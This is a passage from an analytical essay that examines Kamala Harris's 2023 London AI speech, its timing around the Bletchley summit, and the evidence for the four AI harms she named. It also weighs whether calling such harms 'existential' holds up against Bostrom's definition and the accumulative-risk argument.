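Sunak announced the summit that same month and went to Washington to get Biden's support for it, but the official does not mention the summit when describing June. Aides also like to credit their boss with getting things done, and other people must have pushed for an order involving so many federal agencies.

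American officials were open about wanting to lead. In the briefing of 1 November, the official wrote that Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI", and that the United States could bring about global action "in a way that only the United States can". The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) similarly describes the day's announcements as a demonstration of American leadership. Harris's aides told Politico that one of her goals was to tell other countries, including Britain, that the American approach should be their blueprint. At the summit itself, Raimondo said that countries had to work together but that "we will compete as nations".

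According to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), Harris gave her speech away from the conference partly to get more press, and her team was pleased with the attention it received. At Bletchley she would have been one of many speakers, and her sessions there were closed to reporters.

The sharpest complaint was that some guests might have to leave Bletchley early. Two sources told Reuters that Harris had invited a number of research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy on 1 November. British executives and lawmakers suggested to Reuters that Washington was trying to overshadow the summit. Reuters named one critic, Sachin Dev Duggal, whom RNZ (2023) identifies as the founder of the London firm Builder.ai.

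It is unclear how much harm the event did. Reuters did not report that anyone had left. Bilbassy-Charters noted a closed meeting with embassy staff after the speech but did not mention one with researchers. The speech alone could have caused the same problem, since it took place in London in the early afternoon and anyone attending would have missed a good part of the summit's first day.

### What British officials said

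British officials denied there was a problem. One told Bloomberg that the United States had informed Britain months earlier of its plan for an institute, and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. An American official said the administration had worked very closely with the British on the summit and the policy announcements. Karen Pierce, the British ambassador in Washington, had already praised Biden's order as an important contribution to a "shared international agenda on AI safety", according to the Post.

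Hosts have an obvious reason to talk this way, because complaining about being upstaged draws attention to it. But the claim about the institute is specific, and it fits with Raimondo announcing the institute at Bletchley, where it could count as one of the summit's results. If Sunak's officials had known about the American plan for months, they knew about it on 26 October, when he promised the "world's first" AI safety institute. He may have wanted to announce his before the Americans announced theirs.

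The British had advance notice of the institute but may not have agreed to everything else, and the embassy event seems to have annoyed them a little. A source in Britain's technology department told Reuters that an American "policy blitz" during the summit was "not necessarily a bad thing", but added, "We would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early." The complaint is mild, but it is believable because it didn't support the government's official position.

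Sunak was consistently warm. When he received Harris at Downing Street a few hours after the speech, he called it "incredibly significant", according to The White House. Politico asked him on its podcast whether Washington's executive order had stolen his thunder, and he replied, "I think actually the opposite." The American record of their meeting, The American Presidency Project's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, mentions a shared commitment to AI rules that reflect democratic values and gives no hint of a dispute.

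Public compliments are weak evidence of what a prime minister thinks, and official readouts usually leave out disagreements. But Sunak had a practical reason to be pleased. He wanted American cooperation, and he ended the summit with an American institute that expected to work closely with his own. At his closing press conference, he said this "was what we wanted to achieve at this summit".

The United States would probably have drawn attention away from Sunak even if nobody in Washington had planned it. Bloomberg cited Stanford University figures showing that Britain's AI industry attracted $4.4 billion of investment in the previous year, less than a tenth of the American total. Most of the leading AI companies were American, and Biden's order put binding duties on them, which Sunak's summit did not. GZERO Media (2023) judged that Biden's order had partly upstaged Sunak, and did not mention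 Harris's speech.

American officials used the week of the summit to get attention and to make the United States look like the leader on AI. They must have known this would take some attention away from Sunak, but that does not mean they wanted to embarrass him. None of the officials who spoke to Politico or Bloomberg, even anonymously, described that as an aim, and the British account of the institute makes it less likely. The charge that Washington set out to upstage its host is therefore unproven, though an email or memoir from someone who planned the trip could still change that.

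## The four harms Harris named: what the cases show

Harris made a factual claim when she described her four examples as threats that were "currently causing harm", so it matters whether people had suffered such harms by 1 November 2023, and what has come out since.

She did not name the senior, the woman or the father, and the White House does not appear to have identified them later. The Hill's *Harris unveils steps to curb AI risks* (2023) printed all four questions without identifying anyone in them. Becker's, a trade publication, linked the first question to health insurers but named no company or patient. The three people may have been composites or illustrations, so it is fairer to ask whether cases like theirs existed.

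### Health cover: nH Predict and the UnitedHealth lawsuit

Medicare is the American public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members now get cover through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a set amount per member. The insurer therefore saves money when a patient leaves a nursing facility early. The average stay costs traditional Medicare about $16,000, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

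naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, developed a tool called nH Predict to estimate how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. A naviHealth employee enters the patient's details, sometimes while the patient is still in hospital, and the tool returns an estimate that includes the length of stay. The estimate doesn't end anything by itself. Payment stops when the insurer issues a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, and the dispute is over how far the estimate decides the date on that notice.

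Harris had a documented basis for her example. On 13 March 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT published an investigation of these predictions. Its opening, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, describes Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm estimated she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying, saying she could return to the apartment where she lived alone.

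STAT also reported that naviHealth pressed employees to keep stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, as Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month* recounts. On a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. If managers enforced that target, human reviewers had almost no room to disagree with the software.

naviHealth denied that the tool made coverage decisions. Its spokesperson told KFF Health News, in *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, that the predictions were "estimates only", meant to help plan a patient's discharge. The same article describes federal rules, due to start in January 2024, that would limit how Medicare Advantage insurers used algorithms in coverage decisions. The Biden administration was therefore already regulating this practice when Harris spoke, which makes it a likely source for her example.

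The best-known lawsuit, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, came too late for Harris to have had it in mind. The families of two dead UnitedHealth members filed it as a proposed class action on 14 November 2023, thirteen days after the speech. They allege that the company used nH Predict to override doctors' judgement and deny care. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, says the tool only guides families and care providers and that the suit "has no merit", according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

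Judge John Tunheim narrowed the case by ruling that federal law displaced several of the state-law claims, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The remaining question is whether the company broke that promise, which is narrower than whether the software was accurate or whether patients needed more care.

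Nobody has yet answered even the narrower question of whether nH Predict is "used to make coverage determinations", which the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) leaves for later. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to January 2017 on how it developed and used the tool, what savings it expected, and what its internal AI Review Board thought of the tool. She did not require the company to produce the source code or the underlying data, so the case may never test how good the predictions were.

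Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence, based on a doctrine that restricts lawsuits over prices filed with regulators. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). One of their measures of damages is the extra premium members paid for human review they say they did not get. A win on that theory would establish that members overpaid, but might provide little evidence of how many lost care they needed.

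Senate investigators have found more about the pattern of refusals than the lawsuit has so far. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of advance requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities in 2022 was nine times the rate in 2019, the year it began using nH Predict.

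That timing is suggestive, but UnitedHealthcare was automating several other steps in the same period. In early 2021 it tested a different model, and an internal committee noted faster reviews and more refusals. In its minutes, the committee attributed the extra refusals to evidence that reviewers had missed, so the company at least thought the model was catching mistakes. Insurers can evidently refuse more care without a new algorithm, since at Humana, another insurer, refusals for long-term acute care hospitals rose 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions for human reviewers. The Senate staff wrote that their data were troubling whether the decisions came from "predictive technology or human discretion", which means they could not separate the two.

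More recent figures have the same limitation. In July 2026, KFF, a health research organisation, summarised two reports by the health department's inspector general, which found that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities, 54% for inpatient rehabilitation and 65% for long-term care hospitals. But according to a declaration in the Lokken case, naviHealth does not use nH Predict for the last two kinds of facility. So the tool can't explain the highest rates, at least where naviHealth handles the requests.

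The appeals figures are more worrying. Of every 1,000 requests for a nursing-facility stay, insurers refused about 120. Patients appealed about 22 of those refusals and won about 21, and nobody challenged the other 98. KFF says the high success rate raises the question of whether insurers routinely refuse appropriate care, though insurers may also grant appeals to keep cases from reaching an outside reviewer, where a loss can lower a plan's quality rating. These figures cover refusals before a stay begins, whereas Walter's insurer stopped paying partway through his.

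Harris described an algorithm kicking a senior "off his healthcare plan", but that did not happen in any of these cases. Walter and the Lokken plaintiffs' relatives lost payment for particular care, and the allegation is about that care, not their membership of the plan. The loss could still be ruinous, because a family may have to pay for the nursing home or take a frail person home.

Software for deciding who qualifies for public insurance fits her literal words better. In Tennessee, people who had lost Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, sued the state in 2020, partly over failures in its automated eligibility system. A federal judge ruled largely in their favour in August 2024, in *A.M.C. v. Smith*. The eligibility system applied programmed rules, though, and many people would not call it AI.

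### Fake sexual images

Researchers knew years before the speech that most deepfakes were pornographic. *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), by the Dutch company Deeptrace, reported 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornographic. But most of the women in the pornographic videos were actresses and singers, so the count showed little about private individuals, such as the woman in Harris's example.

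Surveys are better for that purpose. Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfakes and Digitally Altered Imagery Abuse*, surveyed about 6,100 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Around 14% said somebody had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of them. The question covered ordinary photo editing as well as AI, so the figure is a rough upper limit for deepfakes at the time. It also includes threats, the harm Harris described.

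*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), published after the speech, reports a survey that asked specifically about synthetic images. Of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said they had been victims and 1.8% admitted to doing this to someone else. These small percentages are uncertain, because a few hundred careless or mistaken answers could account for much of the total, and some victims never learn that an image exists. Still, even 1% of adults in ten countries would be millions of people.

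The figure may be higher among young people. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), and 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. In many of the school cases reported in the news, classmates made the images with cheap "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude.

There is much less evidence about abusive partners. None of these headline figures shows how many of the perpetrators were partners or former partners. Harris's scenario is very plausible, because abusive partners often threaten to share real intimate photographs, and an app removes the need for a real one. But nobody knows how often this happens, and threats made at home are among the hardest forms of this abuse to count.

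The law has changed more here than for any of her other examples. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI fakes realistic enough to pass for genuine. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults. Threatening to publish a fake to intimidate or coerce someone, which is close to the situation Harris described, is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of 18 months if the fake shows an adult.

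Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement doesn't help a woman whose partner has only threatened to post an image, so she would have to rely on the criminal provision and on the police taking her seriously.

The European Union instead banned nudification apps. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The EU added it to the AI Act through an amendment passed that summer, and it also covers AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children. Restricting the apps could prevent images that the American law can only punish or remove. The ban will be harder to enforce against anonymous operators abroad or people running downloaded models at home, and it is only a few days old, so there are no results to judge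 yet.

### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition

Police use facial recognition mainly to identify an unknown person. The software compares a photograph of a suspect with a large collection, such as mugshots or driving-licence photos, and returns the most similar faces. Most or all of those faces belong to people other than the suspect. Officers are supposed to treat them as leads and look for separate evidence.

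Robert Williams's case shows how that can go wrong. In 2018 someone stole several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the security video to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned an expired driving-licence photo of Williams as a possible match. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, says in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that he was nowhere near the store at the time.

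Detectives then put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor for the store. The contractor had not been there on the day of the theft and had only watched the same poor video. The contractor's choice of Williams was therefore not independent evidence, because the software had already picked him for looking like the person in that footage. A detective applied for a warrant without telling the magistrate how weak the software match and the line-up identification were.

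In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. He spent thirty hours in a crowded, dirty cell. He later said that by the time he got home, his elder daughter "couldn't even bear to look at my picture".

Williams sued in April 2021 and settled with Detroit on 28 June 2024. The city agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). Its police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result or a line-up that directly follows one. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* adds that the city must audit every case since 2017 in which officers used the technology to get a warrant, and that a court can enforce the agreement for four years.

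Williams may well have been the model for Harris's example, since he was a father and his case was the first publicly reported in the United States. But she spoke of a man "wrongfully imprisoned", and imprisonment usually means a sentence after a conviction. Williams was wrongfully arrested and held in a police cell for thirty hours. Most of the other known cases also involve arrest and time in jail before trial.

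Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail in Missouri for an assault he did not commit, after software matched him to a grainy picture of a partly covered, hooded face. The Washington Post, which investigated his case in January 2025, described him as a 29-year-old father of four. He fits Harris's description better than Williams does, although the public did not hear about him until more than a year after her speech.

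*More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests*, by Yu and Wessler, lists 14 known American cases. Nine of those arrests took place before Harris spoke, but the public knew of only about six at the time. One of the arrests not yet public was that of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother whom Maryland police suspected of bank fraud although she had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail in 2021, and the ACLU did not take her case to the Maryland police departments until about five years later.

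A Kentucky case missing from the ACLU's list brings the total to at least 15. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit continue, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge has not decided whether the detective, who denies wrongdoing, is liable.

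Counts of these cases vary by source and date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine as of March 2026, fewer than the ACLU does. A list can also leave out complications in individual cases. Angela Lipps of Tennessee is suing Fargo, North Dakota, for $10 million after about six months in custody. She says in her own complaint that she spent several of those months in Tennessee while authorities resolved unrelated allegations that she had violated probation, as ABC News reported in *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

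Harris also called the software "biased". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests hundreds of systems on over a billion pairs of photographs of different people. The Federation of American Scientists reports that, among the ten best systems, the rate of false matches was about 23 times higher on average for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men.

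Those ratios have serious limitations. NIST uses country of origin as a stand-in for race, and photographs from different countries can differ in lighting, cameras and labelling errors. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that the racial gap in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5. But NIST tests good-quality photographs, and there is some evidence that the gap grows when images are worse, as they usually are in police work.

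The known arrests fit the same pattern. All three people in Detroit's known cases were Black, as were nine of the ten people Biometric Update counted in its August 2025 article *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*. Several cases made public since then involve white people, so the imbalance now looks less extreme.

It is still hard to prove that bias in the software caused any one arrest. A group-level error rate is not enough to show that Williams would not have been falsely matched if he were white, and Black people may also appear more often in the photo collections that police search. In nearly every well-documented case, officers also ignored evidence that should have stopped them. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the video was not pregnant. "Biased AI facial recognition" fairly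 describes part of the problem, but careless police work did at least as much damage.

### Disinformation and democracy

Harris's last example was people around the world who could no longer "discern fact from fiction" because of a flood of AI-enabled falsehood. One worrying incident came two days before Slovakia's September 2023 election, when a fake recording circulated in which a party leader, Michal Šimečka, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording was the reason.

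Two weeks before the speech, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that making false content cheaper to produce would change less than many feared. They reasoned that such content was never scarce and that its influence is limited by how many people want it and see it.

The 2024 elections gave them considerable support. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, studied cases that Wired had collected from elections around the world. In half of the cases, nobody was trying to deceive voters; some campaigns, for example, used AI for translation. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Because journalists collected the cases, the sample leans towards ones that attracted attention, which if anything should have made AI look more important.

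Other counts were similarly low. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers can't rate a fake that nobody has spotted.

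Romania is the most serious counterexample. In December 2024, its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election, citing among other things the opaque use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence" in the campaign. The intelligence documents the government released mostly described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers. Online manipulation gravely disrupted the election, but there is little evidence that AI-made content was responsible.

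The evidence better supports Harris on people's ability to recognise a fake. Cooke and colleagues (2024), in *As Good As A Coin Toss*, tested 1,276 people on real and synthetic images, audio and video, and their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. This laboratory result is about isolated clips. Voters can also consider who posted a clip and whether anyone else has reported the same thing, so failing such a test doesn't mean they can't work out what is true.

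Doubt about genuine material may be a bigger problem. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran experiments with more than 15,000 American adults and found that politicians could regain some support by falsely dismissing a true scandal as misinformation. The tactic worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. It could become more effective against video if people come to trust video less.

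Newer experiments test AI that argues with people directly, which Harris did not mention. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and was almost three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

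Covert persuasion has had much weaker effects so far. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after one conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. To get the larger effect, a campaign would first have to get people to argue with a chatbot, which few undecided voters are likely to do.

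So the evidence supports worry about AI and elections, but it does not show that AI had made people unable to tell fact from fiction, in 2023 or since, or that it threatens democracy's survival. The 2024 results are less reassuring now, because the models campaigns could use then were much worse at persuasion than today's.

### Ranking the evidence

Wrongful arrest after facial recognition has the strongest evidence of the four harms. The victims have been identified, the charges against them were dropped, and in Williams's case the city paid him and changed its rules. Harris was plainly right that this was already happening, though "imprisoned" was imprecise.

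Fake sexual images come a close second, and would come first by number of people harmed. Several surveys agree that the abuse is widespread, but abusive partners don't appear in the figures. Health cover is third. Insurers ended payment for care after software had predicted a discharge date, and refusals rose while they were automating. But no court has decided whether nH Predict made the decisions, and the patients did not lose their plans. Disinformation is a distant fourth because Harris made her largest claim about it, and later studies have mostly not supported that claim.

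Court cases cannot show how common any of these harms is. To sue, a victim has to learn that software was involved, find a lawyer and have enough time and money to wait. Defendants often never learn of a facial recognition search, according to a Washington Post investigation that the AI Incident Database summarises. In Kimberlee Williams's case, the ACLU says police concealed the search even from the court that issued the warrant. A patient whose insurer stops paying may likewise see only the notice and not learn that software was involved.

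Nobody knows what to divide the incident counts by, either. New York police made 2,878 arrests using facial recognition in the first five years they had it, and the whole country has about 15 known wrongful arrests. Nobody has checked how many of the other arrests were sound, so these figures don't show that errors are very rare. The ACLU's *The Untold Number of People Implicated in Crimes They Didn't Commit* argues that undiscovered cases almost certainly exist, since at least a quarter of America's 18,000 law enforcement agencies have access to such a system. That is very likely right, but there could be dozens of these cases or thousands. The growth of the list since 2023 is no better a guide, because some of the new entries are old arrests that lawyers and reporters only recently found.

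## Does it make sense to call these harms existential?

Harris was at least partly right that the harms she named were already happening, but a harm can be real and very serious without being existential. Whether "existential" fits depends on which meaning she was using.

### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its technical meaning. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. He then sorted risks by scope and intensity alone. Scope could be personal, local or global. Intensity could be "endurable", if the victims could recover or find ways to cope, or "terminal", if the risk would kill them or cripple them irreversibly.

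Bostrom divided risks into six kinds and kept the word "existential" for those that are both global and terminal, meaning they would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

A huge death toll therefore doesn't by itself make a catastrophe existential. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though he added that it could be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be existential either. But an existential catastrophe doesn't have to kill anyone, since a permanent collapse into stagnation would also destroy humanity's potential.

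Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses a finer grid. Its scope runs from one person to almost all future generations, and its severity from "imperceptible" to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. An existential risk is one that would crush humanity across almost all future generations. In both papers, scope and permanence make a risk existential.

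It is useful to have a separate category for disasters nobody recovers from. Bostrom argued that people usually manage danger by trial and error, which can't work for these disasters. Detroit changed its rules on facial recognition after its police wrongly arrested Robert Williams. The change came too late for him but may protect others. After an extinction, nobody would be left to change the rules. If "existential" comes to mean any terrible harm, people lose a convenient word for the cases where learning from mistakes is impossible.

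### Existential for whom?

The best case for Harris's usage defines "existential" relative to the victim. A harm is existential for a person, a democracy or humanity if it destroys the victim or the conditions of the victim's life. English speakers already use the word this way when they call a lawsuit an existential threat to a company. When the victim is humanity, this definition is close to Bostrom's, so the technical meaning becomes one case of a more general one.

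Bostrom's grids give this reading some support, because both include harms that do to one person what an existential catastrophe would do to everyone. His 2002 examples of a personal, terminal outcome were death, permanent severe brain damage and a life sentence in prison. In 2013 he used a fatal car crash. He put these at the same level of severity as existential catastrophes, but he didn't call them existential.

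Most of the known cases behind Harris's examples would not reach the level of existential harm. Williams spent thirty hours in a cell. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail, which is dreadful, but he got out. A patient who loses payment for a nursing home may recover at home or may die for lack of care, and only the second outcome is plainly terminal. Threats from an abusive partner could drive a woman out of her job and home, or the police might stop him in time. Disinformation would have to end a democracy to qualify, and the evidence from recent elections doesn't show that it has.

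A looser test would count anything that wrecks the conditions of a person's life for years. Gatlin's case would qualify, as would many cases of domestic abuse. But a bad divorce or a bankruptcy would too, and Harris gave no threshold that would exclude them. The relational reading makes her usage coherent and fits the worst versions of her examples, but it does not make every wrongful arrest or refused insurance claim existential.

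### The charge of equivocation

Critics can object that Harris used one word in two senses. Spelled out, the argument they have in mind goes like this:

1. Existential threats deserve the highest priority.
2. A wrongful prison sentence is existential for the man who serves it.
3. So a wrongful prison sentence deserves the highest priority.

The first premise is plausible if "existential" means a threat to humanity's whole future, but the second is true only if it means a threat to one man's life, so the conclusion doesn't follow. To show that a harm that ruins one person deserves the same priority as extinction, which ruins everyone, the argument would need a further premise about how harms to different people add up.

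The obvious premise is that harms add up according to the number of people harmed. Extinction would then be about eight billion times worse than the ruin of one life, even before counting future generations. The man's case could match extinction only if extinction were extremely unlikely, or if a great many people were in his position.

Some philosophers reject adding up losses across people. They point out that no single person suffers the total, so the worst that happens to anyone in an extinction is losing everything, which also happens to the man in prison. Even this premise, the most favourable one for equal priority, doesn't quite establish it. It makes his loss as bad as any one person's in an extinction, but eight billion other people would have a complaint as strong as his, and anyone defending equal priority has to explain why their complaints together shouldn't count for more.

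Harris could fairly reply that she never made this argument. In London, she described the present harms as additional threats, and did not say that they were equal to the end of humanity or that they should come first. Her conclusion needs only the premise that governments should try to prevent things that ruin a person's life. Hardly anyone who worries about extinction risk would disagree with that premise, and accepting it doesn't require adding up harms.

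That defeats the charge as an objection to her reasoning, but the charge has more force as a complaint about her wording. In the week of a summit that many people associated with extinction, "existential" sounded more urgent than "very serious" would have, partly because of its technical meaning. A listener could easily have concluded that she considered these harms as serious as extinction.

The reply still leaves a government with one budget to decide how much action each threat should get.

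### An illustrative calculation

The figures here are invented to show how such a decision might work. Suppose AI is certain to ruin 10,000 lives every year, and that a ruined life counts as a death. Suppose also that there is some chance each year that AI kills all eight billion people alive. The expected yearly toll of that risk is its probability multiplied by eight billion, which equals 10,000 deaths when the probability is 1 in 800,000. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year, or 80 times the toll of the present harms.

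The break-even point moves with the number of lives ruined.

| Lives ruined each year | Yearly extinction risk with the same expected toll |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 800 |

Someone who thinks a ruined life is less bad than a death can give it less weight. If a million people each suffer a harm one-hundredth as bad as death, the total is as bad as 10,000 deaths. This weighting matters for Harris's examples, because only about 15 wrongful arrests of this kind are known in the United States, while fake sexual images may have affected millions of people in very different degrees.

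The probability matters at least as much, and nobody can measure it. In one survey, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of human-level AI leading to an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. Spread evenly over a century, that would be about 1 in 2,000 a year, for an expected annual toll of roughly four million. A 0.01% chance over the century would give an expected toll of about 8,000 a year, slightly below the invented figure for present harms. So two people can agree about how bad all these harms are and still disagree about priorities, just because they have more or less guessed different probabilities.

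The calculation also leaves out several things people care about, including future generations. Bostrom argued that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10,000 trillion more human lives are possible. Counting those lives lowers the break-even risk from 1 in 800,000 to one in a trillion. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives.

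Bostrom assumed that a life has the same value whether or not the person already exists. Many people reject this because they think that failing to create a happy person wrongs nobody. Others may accept it but distrust the conclusion, since with so many possible future lives at stake, reducing almost any far-fetched risk of extinction would outweigh helping people who are suffering now. Bostrom called his advice to minimise existential risk a rule of thumb, and wrote that there are clearly other moral ends.

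Someone can reject part of the calculation and still think extinction is worse than its death toll alone implies. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end human history.

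The comparison in the example also ignores certainty, since the 10,000 are counted victims and the 800,000 comes from a multiplication. A minister might reasonably prefer to help people who definitely exist and need it. But uncertainty can also mean that the risk is larger than estimated. Bostrom points out that when an analysis puts a disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake is usually far higher, and most of the real risk may come from that possibility.

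An expected death toll also doesn't show who bears the harm. Extinction would kill everyone, including the people who built the AI and profited from it, while a false facial recognition match harms one person who had no say in buying the software. A city whose police jail an innocent man has also wronged him and owes him something, which a count of expected deaths leaves out. Anyone who cares about fairness could give present harms extra weight for these reasons, though it is hard to say how much.

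Finally, a budget should depend on what the money can change. Suppose a new rule would prevent half of the 10,000 ruined lives. If the extinction risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, the same money would have to cut that risk by about 0.6% to do as much good. Nobody could tell whether a research programme had made a change as small as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,063, whereas the effect of the rule would show up in court records and complaints within a few years. The calculation is useful for finding where two people disagree, but it can't settle how a government should spend its money.

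### Could present harms add up to an existential risk?

Some researchers think present harms could help cause an existential catastrophe. If they are right, the choice between addressing present harms and preventing such a catastrophe is partly false.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen made an early version of this argument in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). They argued that harms from existing systems can worsen existential risks without being existential themselves, for example by complicating society's response to those risks. They called these harms "existential risk factors" and presented their paper as a first step.

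Kasirzadeh (2024), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, starts *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* from the way researchers usually separate AI ethics from existential risk. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, told CNN in 2023 that Timnit Gebru's concerns about AI ethics were not "existentially serious" in the way that his own were. Kasirzadeh thinks this separation rests on a "decisive" picture of existential risk, in which a superintelligent system destroys humanity in a sudden, large-scale event. She proposes an alternative "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

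Her main illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public argument almost impossible, and badly secured household devices have given criminals a way into critical systems. Governments watch everyone and few people trust them. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer believe official information won't cooperate with the emergency response. Regional conflicts grow into wars. None of these problems would be existential alone, but each makes the next harder to contain.

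This is compatible with Bostrom's definition, which requires scope and permanence but not speed. His 2002 paper has a category called "whimpers", for futures in which a civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses everything of value. Kasirzadeh adds an account of how ordinary social harms could lead to that outcome.

She answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The example shows that a shock can spread around the world in weeks, but not that the damage would be permanent, as it must be to count as existential. Economies and supply chains largely recovered from COVID-19.

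Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a stronger objection. Jedlička argues that in Kasirzadeh's scenario, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster with no serious opposition. Real societies notice harm, argue about it and fight back. This objection is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and argues that the ability to recover wears down. But she gives little reason to expect that ability to wear down enough to prevent recovery, and people have fought back a good deal against the harms in Harris's own examples, through lawsuits, a federal law making it a crime to publish fake sexual images, and new rules for Detroit's police.

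Jedlička argues that conflict over AI could itself cause sudden upheaval, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. That possibility makes a smooth path to either disaster or safety less likely.

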